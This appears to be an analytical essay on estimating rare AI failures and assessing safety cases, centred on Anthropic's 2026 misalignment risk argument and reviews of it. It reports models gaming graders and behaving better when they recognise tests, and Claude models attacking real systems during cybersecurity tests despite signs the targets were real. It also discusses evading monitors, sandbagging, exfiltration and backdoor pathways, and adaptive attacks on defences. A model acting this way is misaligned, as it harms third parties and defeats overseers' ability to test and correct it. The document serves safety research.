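The experiments covered increases of up to three orders of magnitude, while a popular model may receive billions of requests a day. The line might bend beyond the tested range. The method also assumes that the test requests come from the same source as the real ones and that attackers don't adapt to the model, so it has the same weakness as Good–Turing estimation.

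### Estimating the chance of a rare answer

Measuring p directly takes many samples when p is small, but *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is still worth doing. The paper tested several safety-trained models on 313 harmful questions, without trying to get around their training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the questions. With 10,000 sampled answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1 per cent to 27 per cent.

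They then found a way to estimate such chances with far fewer samples. Importance sampling draws answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, in which harmful answers are common, and corrects for the difference. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to

P(answer from the real model) / P(answer from the unsafe version)

Suppose the unsafe version answers harmfully half the time, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely from it as from the real model. The estimate for the real model is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. The method's estimates agreed with those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate chances of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers, a sample size at which ordinary sampling would usually find no harmful answers. The estimate can be too low if the unsafe version rarely fails in the way the real model does.

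The estimates were very sensitive to wording. Another AI model rewrote each question 25 times without trying to make it more persuasive. For one question, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 per cent with the worst of the 25 rewrites. Finding no harmful answers to a fixed list of questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will answer safely when people ask the same things in their own words.

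Angell and colleagues used extreme value theory to predict the worst case among new questions, and the predictions were accurate. Their test was easier than the one Jones and colleagues used, because it forecast to only a little over twice as many questions as it started from. A random split also put rewordings of the same questions in both the set used to make the forecast and the set used to test it. The method requires access to the model's weights and a grader that recognises harm.

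### Rates too small to observe

Some failures are so rare that testers may never find an example. A million clean tests provide almost no information about whether the failure rate is one in 10¹⁰ or one in 10²⁰. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how to tell such rates apart. They tested methods for estimating how often a random input would make a very small language model choose a particular next word or word fragment. They picked cases with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and determined the correct values by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. The methods they tested could run the model only 65,536 times.

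The better methods were forms of importance sampling, which looked for inputs that produced the rare output. The other approach needed no example of the failure. It split the model's internal activity on each sample into two parts, then paired every first part with every second part as if the two were independent. This turned n real samples into n² artificial ones, some of which might show a failure absent from the real ones.

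Wu and Hilton remain interested in this second approach because searching cannot work in some cases. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled summary of its input designed so that nobody can work back to the input. Finding an input that gives one particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate because the outputs behave like random numbers. No red team would catch a model that misbehaved only on such an input, but a good enough estimate might still reveal the risk.

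*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes how both approaches go wrong. Importance sampling often gives an estimate of exactly zero when its search finds nothing. The recombination method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events because the two parts of the activity aren't independent. Parulekar and Liu instead break a rare event into a series of more common steps. If a model's activity has to pass six thresholds before a failure, and one in ten of the cases that reach each threshold passes it, the chance of failure is one in a million. Testers can estimate the probability of each step from a modest number of samples.

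The new method was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted more, the recombination method could do better because it tended to overestimate, which is the error a safety argument usually has reason to prefer. These results all come from small models and single words, so nobody yet knows whether the methods would work for a long plan carried out by an agent.

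### Searching for failures

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), Redwood Research tried to use directed search to make a system extremely reliable. A model had to continue a story without injuring any of the characters. Fictional injury was a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A second model acted as a filter, rejecting continuations that seemed to contain an injury. In a process called adversarial training, people searched for injuries that the filter missed, and the researchers trained the filter on these and then repeated the search.

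After three rounds, failures took about twice as long to find. People needed an average of 26 minutes to find one with a software tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. But at 26 minutes each, a team with 1,000 hours to spend would still find about 2,300 failures, if the pace held. The researchers also found more blatant failures than the people they had hired, because they searched in different ways.

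Random sampling could not detect an improvement. Among about 100,000 ordinary continuations, 2,447 contained an injury, and the original and final filters each missed two of them. With two failures instead of none, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 6.3, so the true share of missed injuries could be as high as 0.26 per cent for either filter. In Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" because the team had hoped for much higher reliability.

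The strength of a search depends on who does the searching, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed for 12 published defences of language models. Some of the defences were meant to stop users from getting harmful answers, and others to stop hidden instructions in a document or web page from taking over the model. Most of the original papers reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but their tests usually used a fixed list of known attacks or a weak automated attacker. Nasr and colleagues used attackers who adapted to each defence and had plenty of computing power. These attackers succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

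The original figures may well have been correct for the attackers in the original tests, but it was a mistake to treat them as evidence about attackers in general. In effect, the covered set contained only people who would reuse old attacks and give up when those failed. Some of the defences may still be useful against such people, and Nasr and colleagues say this about filters that block suspicious text.

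Even the stronger automated attacks missed failures that people found. On a subset of the tests, an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a public competition collectively succeeded every time. This compares one program with many people, but many people can also attack a popular AI system. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove a defence robust, and can at most show that serious attempts to break it failed.

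A developer can roughly estimate how many kinds of failure red teaming has missed by having two teams work separately and comparing their findings. Suppose one team finds 20 kinds of failure, the other finds 30, and 10 kinds are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's kinds, so perhaps it found half of all kinds, which would make 60 in total. Together the teams have found 40, so about 20 remain. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams will tend to find the easy failures, which increases the overlap.

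Wu and Hilton point out that a red team's findings can be turned into an estimate of the failure rate if someone can calculate how much more likely the team was than an ordinary user to try each input. This calculation is possible for some automated searches but not for a person who tries whatever comes to mind, so that person's findings are examples of failures and can't be used to estimate the rate.

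### When the model recognises the test

Everything so far assumes that a model behaves the same way under test as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, puts this in doubt. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use by showing each model records of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asking which was which. The score is the chance that a model will rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

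These scores show what models can recognise when asked, not whether they notice it unprompted or act on it. The evidence on whether they act on it is mixed. According to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues compared how readily 25 models complied with requests in different settings, and found a gap above 1 per cent in only five. The paper also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' written remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did.

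A gap of 1 per cent is small for most purposes, but more than thirty times the failure rate that 10,000 clean tests can rule out. There is also evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* describes experiments in which researchers altered the internal activity linked to evaluation awareness, which changed the models' behaviour on safety tests. Testers also cannot rely on a model to mention that it suspects a test. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Deckenbach and colleagues found that what a model has learned about evaluations in training may make it act more safely even when it writes nothing about being tested.

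*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model. The evaluator considered its own results unreliable because the model's output so often included remarks that it was being tested.

For random sampling, the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a model recognises a share a of the tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the remaining tests can reveal a failure, so the rule of three becomes 3/(n(1 − a)). With 10,000 clean tests, the limits are:

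| Share of tests the model recognises | Highest failure rate in use, with 95% confidence | Failures compatible with this in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 50% | 0.06% | 600,000 |
| 90% | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 99% | 3% | 30 million |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

A cautious model could avoid detection even better by misbehaving only when it was sure that the situation was real. It might then behave well in every test, including those it did not recognise, and the last row would apply. Good–Turing estimates and tail forecasts would also fail, because they extrapolate from how the model behaved in tests.

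Models may recognise directed searches more easily, because red teams often invent unusual situations to tempt a model into misbehaving, and these can look contrived. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* cites evidence that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to tests of ability. Recognition is less of a problem when the danger is a human attacker, because a model that refuses a request that looks like a test will probably also refuse a criminal who sends the same request. When the danger is the model's own aims, an unsuccessful search could mean that the model has no harmful aims or that it recognised the test. Poor results on ability tests are similarly ambiguous if the model might be sandbagging.

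The obvious remedy is to make tests look like real use. When Williams and colleagues had new models continue real conversations, the models showed close to the same level of evaluation awareness as in live traffic, and far less than in traditional tests. Realistic tests are harder to build for an agent that works with files, websites and other programs, because testers have to imitate all of those convincingly. Continuing real conversations also gives up the main advantage of a directed search, the ability to examine dangerous situations that hardly ever arise in ordinary conversations.

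Ziegler described to Filan one strategy that a model could use even if tests were perfectly realistic. A model that cannot tell tests from real use could misbehave at random, rarely enough that testers would probably never see it but often enough that it would probably happen at some point in wide use.

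## Combining the limits in one argument

Testing alone can't rule out a policy that recognises tests, so developers combine it with other kinds of evidence. Anthropic did this in the section of its August 2026 *Risk Report* on misalignment in high-stakes settings. The report came out on 14 August and covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The argument concerns Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model, known only as Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and doesn't plan to release.

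### What the argument covers

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz goes through Anthropic's argument claim by claim and quotes its definitions. Anthropic calls a single computation misaligned if it could plausibly affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's published rules for its models. Sloppy code and honest mistakes don't count, however much damage they do.

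Anthropic then lists eight pathways by which misalignment could lead to catastrophe:

1. The model holds back effort across a wide range of safety research.
2. It sabotages particular pieces of safety research.
3. It plants backdoors in code for later misaligned models to use.
4. It poisons the training data of later models.
5. It copies itself out of the company and operates on its own.
6. It keeps an unauthorised copy running inside the company.
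7. It undermines research at other large AI developers.
8. It undermines decisions in major governments.

The argument also sorts misalignment by how easily people could find it. Misalignment is known if there is reason to think it exists. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so it should turn up in training or testing. Context-dependent misalignment needs conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. Anthropic calls misalignment severe if it could contribute to one of the eight pathways. The risk then has three parts:

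risk = known + unknown severe pervasive + unknown severe context-dependent

Each part is a product:

chance that it exists × expected harm if it exists × share of that harm not prevented

Mowshowitz calls these formulas accounting identities. They are true of any model, safe or dangerous, so the argument depends entirely on the estimates. Anthropic gives its estimates in words:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
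|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because people have observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Combined with expected harm | Low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Anthropic is least confident in its safeguards against unknown pervasive misalignment, and it makes no separate claim about how much harm such misalignment would do. Its case against this danger therefore depends mostly on Claim 3, that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

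The boundary between the two unknown kinds may matter less than it appears to in the table. Mowshowitz points out that the narrow condition could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. Testers would almost never see such misalignment, but the condition could hold for much of the model's real work. Anthropic lists a similar limitation, that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

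### Four ways of narrowing the set

The claims use all the methods of the preceding sections except proof:

| Method | Claim | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 1 | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| Prior | 3.1 | Experience with earlier models makes unknown pervasive misalignment unlikely |
| Prior | 3.2 | Experiments in deliberately training misaligned models make it somewhat unlikely |
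| Prior | 3.3 | The training of these particular models is somewhat unlikely to have produced it |
| Testing | 3.4 | The alignment assessment makes it unlikely |
| Threat modelling | 7 | The list of pathways is sufficient |

Claims 3.1 and 3.2 resemble arguments that Anthropic made for Opus 4.6. But the company has become less sure of Claim 3.2 since an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

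Anthropic repeated its scan of training environments, this time with a Claude Mythos model. Mowshowitz considers this a good check but notes that it assumes each task works as it appears to. A task that can't be done honestly, or that has an unintended shortcut, may reward behaviour that nobody would predict from its description.

None of claims 3.1 to 3.4 is stronger than "unlikely", but together they support "very unlikely". This is reasonable if each claim adds separate evidence. Suppose an author starts with even odds that a model has unknown pervasive misalignment. Suppose also that a benign model would always give a favourable result on each of the four lines of evidence, and a misaligned model would do so one time in five. If the results are independent, a misaligned model would give four favourable results with probability 1/625. Observing all four would therefore reduce the probability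 that this model is misaligned to 0.16 per cent.

Now add a 5 per cent chance that the misaligned model can hide well enough to get all four favourable results every time. The probability of four favourable results from a misaligned model is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 1/625 ≈ 0.052

The chance that the model is misaligned is now about 4.9 per cent, roughly thirty times the earlier figure. Most of the strength of the four results came from assuming that nothing could spoil them all at once.

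### Why Claim 1 carries the others

Strong covert capabilities could spoil them in this way. Anthropic uses this term for an ability to intentionally undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate and restrain its models. In February, the first claim Anthropic listed was about prior expectations from training, but by August it was that the models are probably poor at hiding.

Most of the other claims rely on people not having seen severe pervasive misalignment. Nobody saw it in earlier models, and neither the alignment assessment nor monitoring of internal use found it. Each of these results is evidence against misalignment only if a misaligned model would probably have shown detectable signs. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

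An experiment in the report illustrates what Claim 1 adds. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means. It cheated more often when it had some idea of a grader, and otherwise looked fairly well aligned. When the researchers presented a set of impossible programming tasks as a test for cheating, it cheated much less. The amount of cheating alone would have misled a tester, but the tester could have found the explanation in the model's reasoning, where it often wrote that it was holding back because the test called for honesty.

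Claim 1 is, in effect, that dangerous models would still leave this sort of trace. Anthropic's evidence is that its models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, keeping relevant thoughts out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving selectively. Much of this depends on the written reasoning being informative. Mowshowitz worries that training could teach models to obscure it, and notes that Anthropic disclosed that it had exposed such reasoning to grading pressure.

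The evidence for Claim 1 also comes largely from tests, which makes the argument circular, because a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test of them and fail it on purpose. The elicitation methods described earlier can help to break this circularity, since fine-tuning recovered hidden abilities even from models that resisted prompting. Gradual development also helps, because if each model is only slightly better than the last, there should be a stage at which models try to hide things and do it badly. However, the relevant abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow, which Anthropic lists as a limitation.

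Even if no model can hide the evidence, people will find it only if they look in the right place. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic found the incidents only through a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI, and asks whether Anthropic would notice severe misalignment.

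Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a gap in the review. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the models did) and reported three incidents. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked in a follow-up letter whether Anthropic could affirm that these were the only ones. There was a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts of runs with internet access that the search had missed. Anthropic came across these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR.

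Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. It is much stronger evidence than the original search because it covered far more of the transcripts where an incident could have occurred. However, four known incidents is a small sample for judging how many others the search might have missed.

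### Barriers that fail together

The warning from Clymer and colleagues about shared causes of failure applies to any set of barriers that must all fail before harm occurs. Three barriers that each fail one time in ten, independently, will all fail one time in 1,000. The calculation changes if all three rely on an assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and none of them works if it is. The chance that all three fail is then

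0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1 per cent

This is about fifty times the figure for independent barriers. The author's choice of improvement now matters a great deal:

| Arrangement | Chance that every barrier fails |
|---|---|
| Three barriers with a shared assumption, as above | 5.1% |
| Make each barrier ten times as reliable | 5.0% |
| Add a fourth barrier that relies on the same assumption | 5.0% |
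| Reduce the doubt about the assumption from 5% to 1% | 1.1% |
| Add a fourth barrier that doesn't rely on the assumption | 0.5% |

The fourth barrier in the last row fails one time in ten, like the others, but it helps so much because it still works when the shared assumption is false. If the assumption is that the model can't hide, a proved sandbox could be such a barrier, because the proof holds however deceptive the model is. It would not help, though, if someone outside the sandbox accidentally gave the model internet access.

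An author can state a worst case without knowing anything about how the barriers depend on each other. The chance that all three fail can't exceed the chance that any particular one does, so it is at most one in ten. Any lower figure needs evidence that the failures don't coincide.

Claim 5 shows a similar problem within a single safeguard. For most reversible harms from internal use, Anthropic argues in four steps:

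1. A model that set out to cause serious harm would probably have to make several attempts.
2. Some attempts would probably happen where Anthropic monitors the model.
3. Monitoring would probably catch at least one of them.
4. Anthropic would then probably prevent the harm.

If each of the four steps is 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, the whole chain is only about 66 per cent likely to hold. To be 90 per cent sure of the conclusion, Anthropic would need about 97.5 per cent confidence in every step.

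The third step also depends on whether monitoring misses attempts at random. If a monitor has an independent 30 per cent chance of catching each attempt, it will catch at least one of ten attempts 97 per cent of the time. But if it always catches some methods and never catches others, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it catches the model's method, the chance of detection stays at 30 per cent however many times the model uses that method. Mowshowitz makes the same distinction about Anthropic's monitoring, and worries much more about misses that follow a predictable pattern than about random ones.

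Mowshowitz's reason for rejecting Claim 6 is also about dependence. If pervasive misalignment exists and nobody knows about it, it has already escaped every test meant to find it, so safeguards that rely on noticing misbehaviour probably won't stop it either. Anthropic's formula therefore needs the share of harm that safeguards would fail to prevent from a model that has already gone undetected. Suppose safeguards stop 90 per cent of the harm from ordinary misbehaviour but only 20 per cent from such a model. Using the ordinary figure would understate this part of the risk by a factor of eight. Anthropic makes some allowance for this by saying "somewhat likely", but Mowshowitz thinks it is too little.

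### Harm outside the eight pathways

All these estimates concern harm through the eight pathways. Claim 7 is that this list of pathways is sufficient, so the estimates don't include the probability, in the author's view, that the claim is false.

Anthropic supports Claim 7 mainly by saying that it thought carefully about how misalignment could cause catastrophe and found these pathways. Mowshowitz considers the list useful but does not think that ruling out these pathways goes far towards ruling out all others. Anthropic wrote the list and then built its defences with it in mind, so doing well against those eight pathways is weak evidence that it would do well against a ninth. He compares this to testing a model on its training data. The list would be better evidence if nobody had prepared for its pathways specifically, as in a held-out test. An outside team could approximate this by writing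 its own list without seeing Anthropic's, then checking how many of the new pathways the existing safeguards would block.

Mowshowitz also objects to limiting the argument to intentional harm. In his account, the events at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face hack mostly involved incidental damage, including to the company's own training process. A model that corrupts safety research while pursuing an unrelated goal can do as much harm as one that deliberately sabotages it.

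Claim 8 covers misalignment that a person or another AI system creates on purpose. Anthropic rates this risk as low because it would be hard to insert a serious flaw unnoticed, and because few people capable of it would want a catastrophe. Mowshowitz replies that someone could introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and cause much worse harm than they intended. In that case, an argument about the saboteur's motives would not rule out a catastrophe.

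### From "very low" to "low"

The overall rating rose from very low in February to low in August. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believed its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because of the additional uncertainty, citing the cybersecurity incidents. This amounts to adding an allowance to the bound for the possibility that the argument is wrong.

Mowshowitz points out that the total should have been at least "low", because Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and a sum of risks can't be smaller than one of its parts. He is inclined to call the overall risk medium, but he knows of no strict definition of these ratings. Without one, the ratings can't be added up, because whether five low risks are still low in total depends on what number "low" stands for.

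Outside reviewers could check only part of this argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review for METR as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text.

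By contrast, for its November review of the section on automated research, METR received a private version of the report and extensive other data that Anthropic had not published. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

The difference in access affects how much a second opinion is worth. A reviewer with only the written argument can find a conclusion that doesn't follow or a missing pathway. But if the company ran a test badly and described it as sound, both judgements will probably be wrong for the same reason. METR's private correspondence about the incomplete scan for Opus 4.6 shows the value of asking for more information.

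The August report also includes Claude's assessment of the report's reasoning. Mowshowitz notes that Claude shared his worry that training might have taught the models to do well on the alignment assessment specifically. Such criticism is useful when it is correct, but Claude's approval would add little support to Claim 1, because a model that could hide its goals from testers could presumably also write a reassuring review.

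### Putting a number on confidence

Safety engineers have tried to replace words like "likely" with probabilities. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method to part of Goemans and colleagues' safety case template about cyberattacks. The method has an author first show that the argument is logically sound, then search for defeaters (specific reasons why a claim might be false), and finally estimate how confident to be in each part.

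Barrett and colleagues combined the estimates in two ways. The product method multiplies the confidence in each part, which assumes that the parts are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubt about each part and subtracts the total from 1. Their fragment had only seven parts, all of which had to be true. To reach 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3 per cent confidence in every part by either method:

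0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993

1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 0.993

The two methods give noticeably different results when the doubts are larger. With 95 per cent confidence in each of the seven parts, the product is 70 per cent and the sum-of-doubts figure is 65 per cent. If the seven parts were always either all true or all false, the figure would be 95 per cent. This kind of dependence therefore raises confidence when every claim has to be true, because the doubts overlap, but lowers it when harm requires several barriers to fail together. The sum of doubts gives the lowest confidence possible under any pattern of dependence, so an author who can't justify independence can still use it.

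These levels of confidence would be hard to reach for a catastrophic risk. If the total doubt had to stay below one in ten million, the seven parts would have to average less than one in 70 million each. Barrett and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear whether any realistic method could provide enough confidence for the most serious harms. They suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help. As with the barriers that share an assumption, however, this gains little if the arguments fail for the same reason.

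They also distinguish the probability in a claim from confidence in the claim. A forecaster may say there is a 1 per cent chance of rain but be only 95 per cent confident in the method behind the forecast. If nothing is known about the chance of rain when the method is wrong, the overall chance could be as high as 5.95 per cent, by the formula from Bishop and colleagues. A developer can therefore choose between a strong claim that few people believe and a weaker one that deserves more confidence. Barrett and colleagues' example of a weaker claim states an upper limit on the probability that harm exceeds a given number of lives or dollars.

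One proposal for making the estimates reproducible is a version of the Delphi method in which language models play all the experts. Each model gives a separate estimate, then revises it after seeing the others' reasoning. Other people can rerun the procedure and read how it reached each number, which they can't easily do with one engineer's judgement. The estimates may still be wrong. Models trained on similar data are likely to share mistakes, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent experts.

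Feakins and colleagues have a more basic objection to the kind of argument these numbers would apply to. They think AI safety cases risk becoming "paper safety", documents that approve a decision somebody has already made. They criticise the same cyber template that Barrett and colleagues used, because it goes directly from evidence to the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. A probability attached to such a claim would measure how strongly its author believes it.

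They propose building the case throughout a system's life, starting before training, so that the case can change the system's design. Anthropic has moved some way in this direction. It now reviews models before wide internal use, and it first tried Model 2 in places with better controls. But Mowshowitz reports that this early review is much shorter and that most or all of its evidence comes from older versions of the model. Evidence from before the final stage of training would not reveal a problem introduced during that stage.

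In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready to verify safety cases. She argues that companies' claims are too general and imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Even a bound on the risk over the next few months is hard to defend, because AI might suddenly speed up its own development.

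Cotra wants uniform standards eventually, including internationally, but thinks they require a shared understanding of the current risk and of which safety practices work. She therefore thinks outside investigators should focus on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy methods that work, independent scientists could join the debate, and readers could judge whether the evaluators were competent. She accepts that full openness is unrealistic. METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face incident described its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

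Her proposal and Barrett and colleagues' method could work together. Barrett and colleagues rank defeaters by how much each would reduce confidence, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to be correct and how much work it would take to resolve. That ranking could help investigators decide what evidence to produce first. For Anthropic's August argument, doubts about covert capabilities would rank near the top, because so many other claims depend on resolving them. An outside team could try to elicit those capabilities and publish what it tried, including failed attempts. The results would be useful even to readers who don't trust Anthropic's ratings.

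## Noticing behaviour outside the assumed set

Nobody can resolve every doubt before a system goes into use, so an author should also plan for the argument turning out to be wrong. A claim such as "the model is unlikely to attack outside systems" gives the people who monitor the model little to look for. It is more useful to write down each possibility the argument excludes, an observation that would contradict the exclusion, and what happens if someone makes that observation. For a coding agent inside a company, part of the list might be:

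| Excluded possibility | Observation that would contradict it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can reach the internet | The network log shows an outside connection | All runs stop and the argument lapses |
| The agent carries on after learning that a system is off limits | A reviewer finds one such run | The claim about conduct lapses until someone explains the run |
| The agent is far more able than the version in the tests | It beats the developer's written forecast by a stated margin | The developer repeats the ability tests before wider use |
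| Something changes that nobody listed | None in particular | The argument lapses after six months anyway |

These conditions help only if someone would probably notice a breach. Suppose the author thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that an exclusion is false. Six months without an alarm would lower that to about 0.5 per cent if monitoring had a 90 per cent chance of revealing a false exclusion in that time, but only to 4.5 per cent if it had a 10 per cent chance.

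### Conditions that end an argument

Anthropic (2025) included a list of this kind in its pilot sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4. The list has 13 claims on which the conclusion depends. Each comes with an example of something that would undermine it unless further investigation restored it. Some of the examples concern new models, and others concern the company or the outside world:

- A new method lets a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4 on one of the tests of its ability to commit sabotage.
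- A model's performance on risky tasks peaks early in fine-tuning and then slowly declines for no clear reason, which might mean that it is sandbagging.
- A model works in a setting where fewer than 25 technical staff can meaningfully see what it does.
- Credible reports emerge that a major government lets a language model heavily influence high-stakes decisions.

Anthropic checked all 13 claims for Opus 4.1 and found that each still held. The argument didn't cover Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 because both recognised tests more often, and Sonnet was also more capable. The company had released both before it finished the report, so the argument never applied to its newest models, as readers could easily see from the conditions.

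METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low for the models within this scope, but recommended that Anthropic state more clearly which evidence was critical, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out differently. One of Anthropic's main claims was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR suggested specifying how long such a task would be. Without a definition, almost no observation could contradict the claim, because a defender could reply that the task was not complex enough.

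METR also recommended that Anthropic forecast each model's performance, so that surprises would stand out, and keep better records of incidents to share with reviewers. Reviewers can also uncover doubtful assumptions by questioning the developer. During its review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, and the company first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

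One of the pilot conditions applies only if a model that has passed an alignment audit surprises people by trying to do something severely misaligned, and only if this could make one of the report's nine pathways to catastrophe much more dangerous. Attacking an unrelated company during a test is not one of the nine. If the condition had covered the models of 2026, someone reading it literally could have decided that the incidents of that year did not undermine the argument. A safer condition would apply to any severe action that nobody predicted.

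### Four incidents and two assumptions

The 2026 incidents involved four Claude models and seven runs, all in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Each test asked a model to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The tests should have been harmless if either of two assumptions held. The assumption about the environment was that the model had no internet access. The assumption about behaviour was that a model that did reach a real system would heed the evidence that it was real and stop.

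The assumption about the surroundings failed because of a misconfiguration. The first incident happened in January, but neither Anthropic nor its partner noticed the misconfiguration until July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the three incidents that Anthropic then knew of closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, based on the models' written reasoning, which often described the targets as part of the exercise.

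*If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* argues that a bad action alone doesn't show that a model is misaligned, and that closer study has usually turned up a benign explanation. In this case, the explanation became less benign after closer study. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models showed biased reasoning and recklessness, and that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote.

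The main evidence came from restarting the models partway through the original runs, with changes to what they saw:

| Model | How it described the real target | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | It abandoned its plan only when told outright that the target was real |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | From that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns |
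| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Signs that it lacked permission mostly stopped it, but further signs that the target was real did not |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Anthropic had not yet rerun it |

In the most worrying case, Mythos 5, separate copies of the model judged that 79 per cent of the evidence came from real systems when shown each piece on its own. During the incident, the model clearly said the systems were real for only about 1 per cent of its actions. When the researchers strengthened the evidence just before the model committed to its most harmful plan, the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. Its behaviour changed much less, and it still went ahead about 45 per cent of the time.

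A single good outcome can be misleading. In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it recognised a real company, but the reruns suggest that this was luck.

One mistake had also weakened both protections. Anthropic wrongly believed that the tests had no internet connection and said so in the prompts, which gave the models a reason to dismiss signs that their targets were real. When Anthropic later tried one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions because, after reading the model's reasoning, it also concluded that everything was simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half of them.

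An incident at AISI shows the difference between the two assumptions more clearly. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Better isolation would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, but it can't protect against a model that needs the internet for its work.

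The January incident revealed another assumption about the environment, that a model could give up. Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its assigned target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. In reruns of the internal research model's incident, the researchers explicitly told the model it could quit if the environment failed. When it was restarted from the point where it discovered its target was gone, that model gave up within four turns every time.

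### What the transcript searches covered

The search for further incidents also covered only some runs. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, which happened in January, because that run belonged to a group Anthropic had not identified as having internet access. Reading the 141,006 included runs more carefully would not have uncovered it.

The second search relied much less on that judgement, because its 481 million transcripts included training environments and many tests unrelated to security. An automatic filter looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed about 2 per cent of the transcripts to Claude for review.

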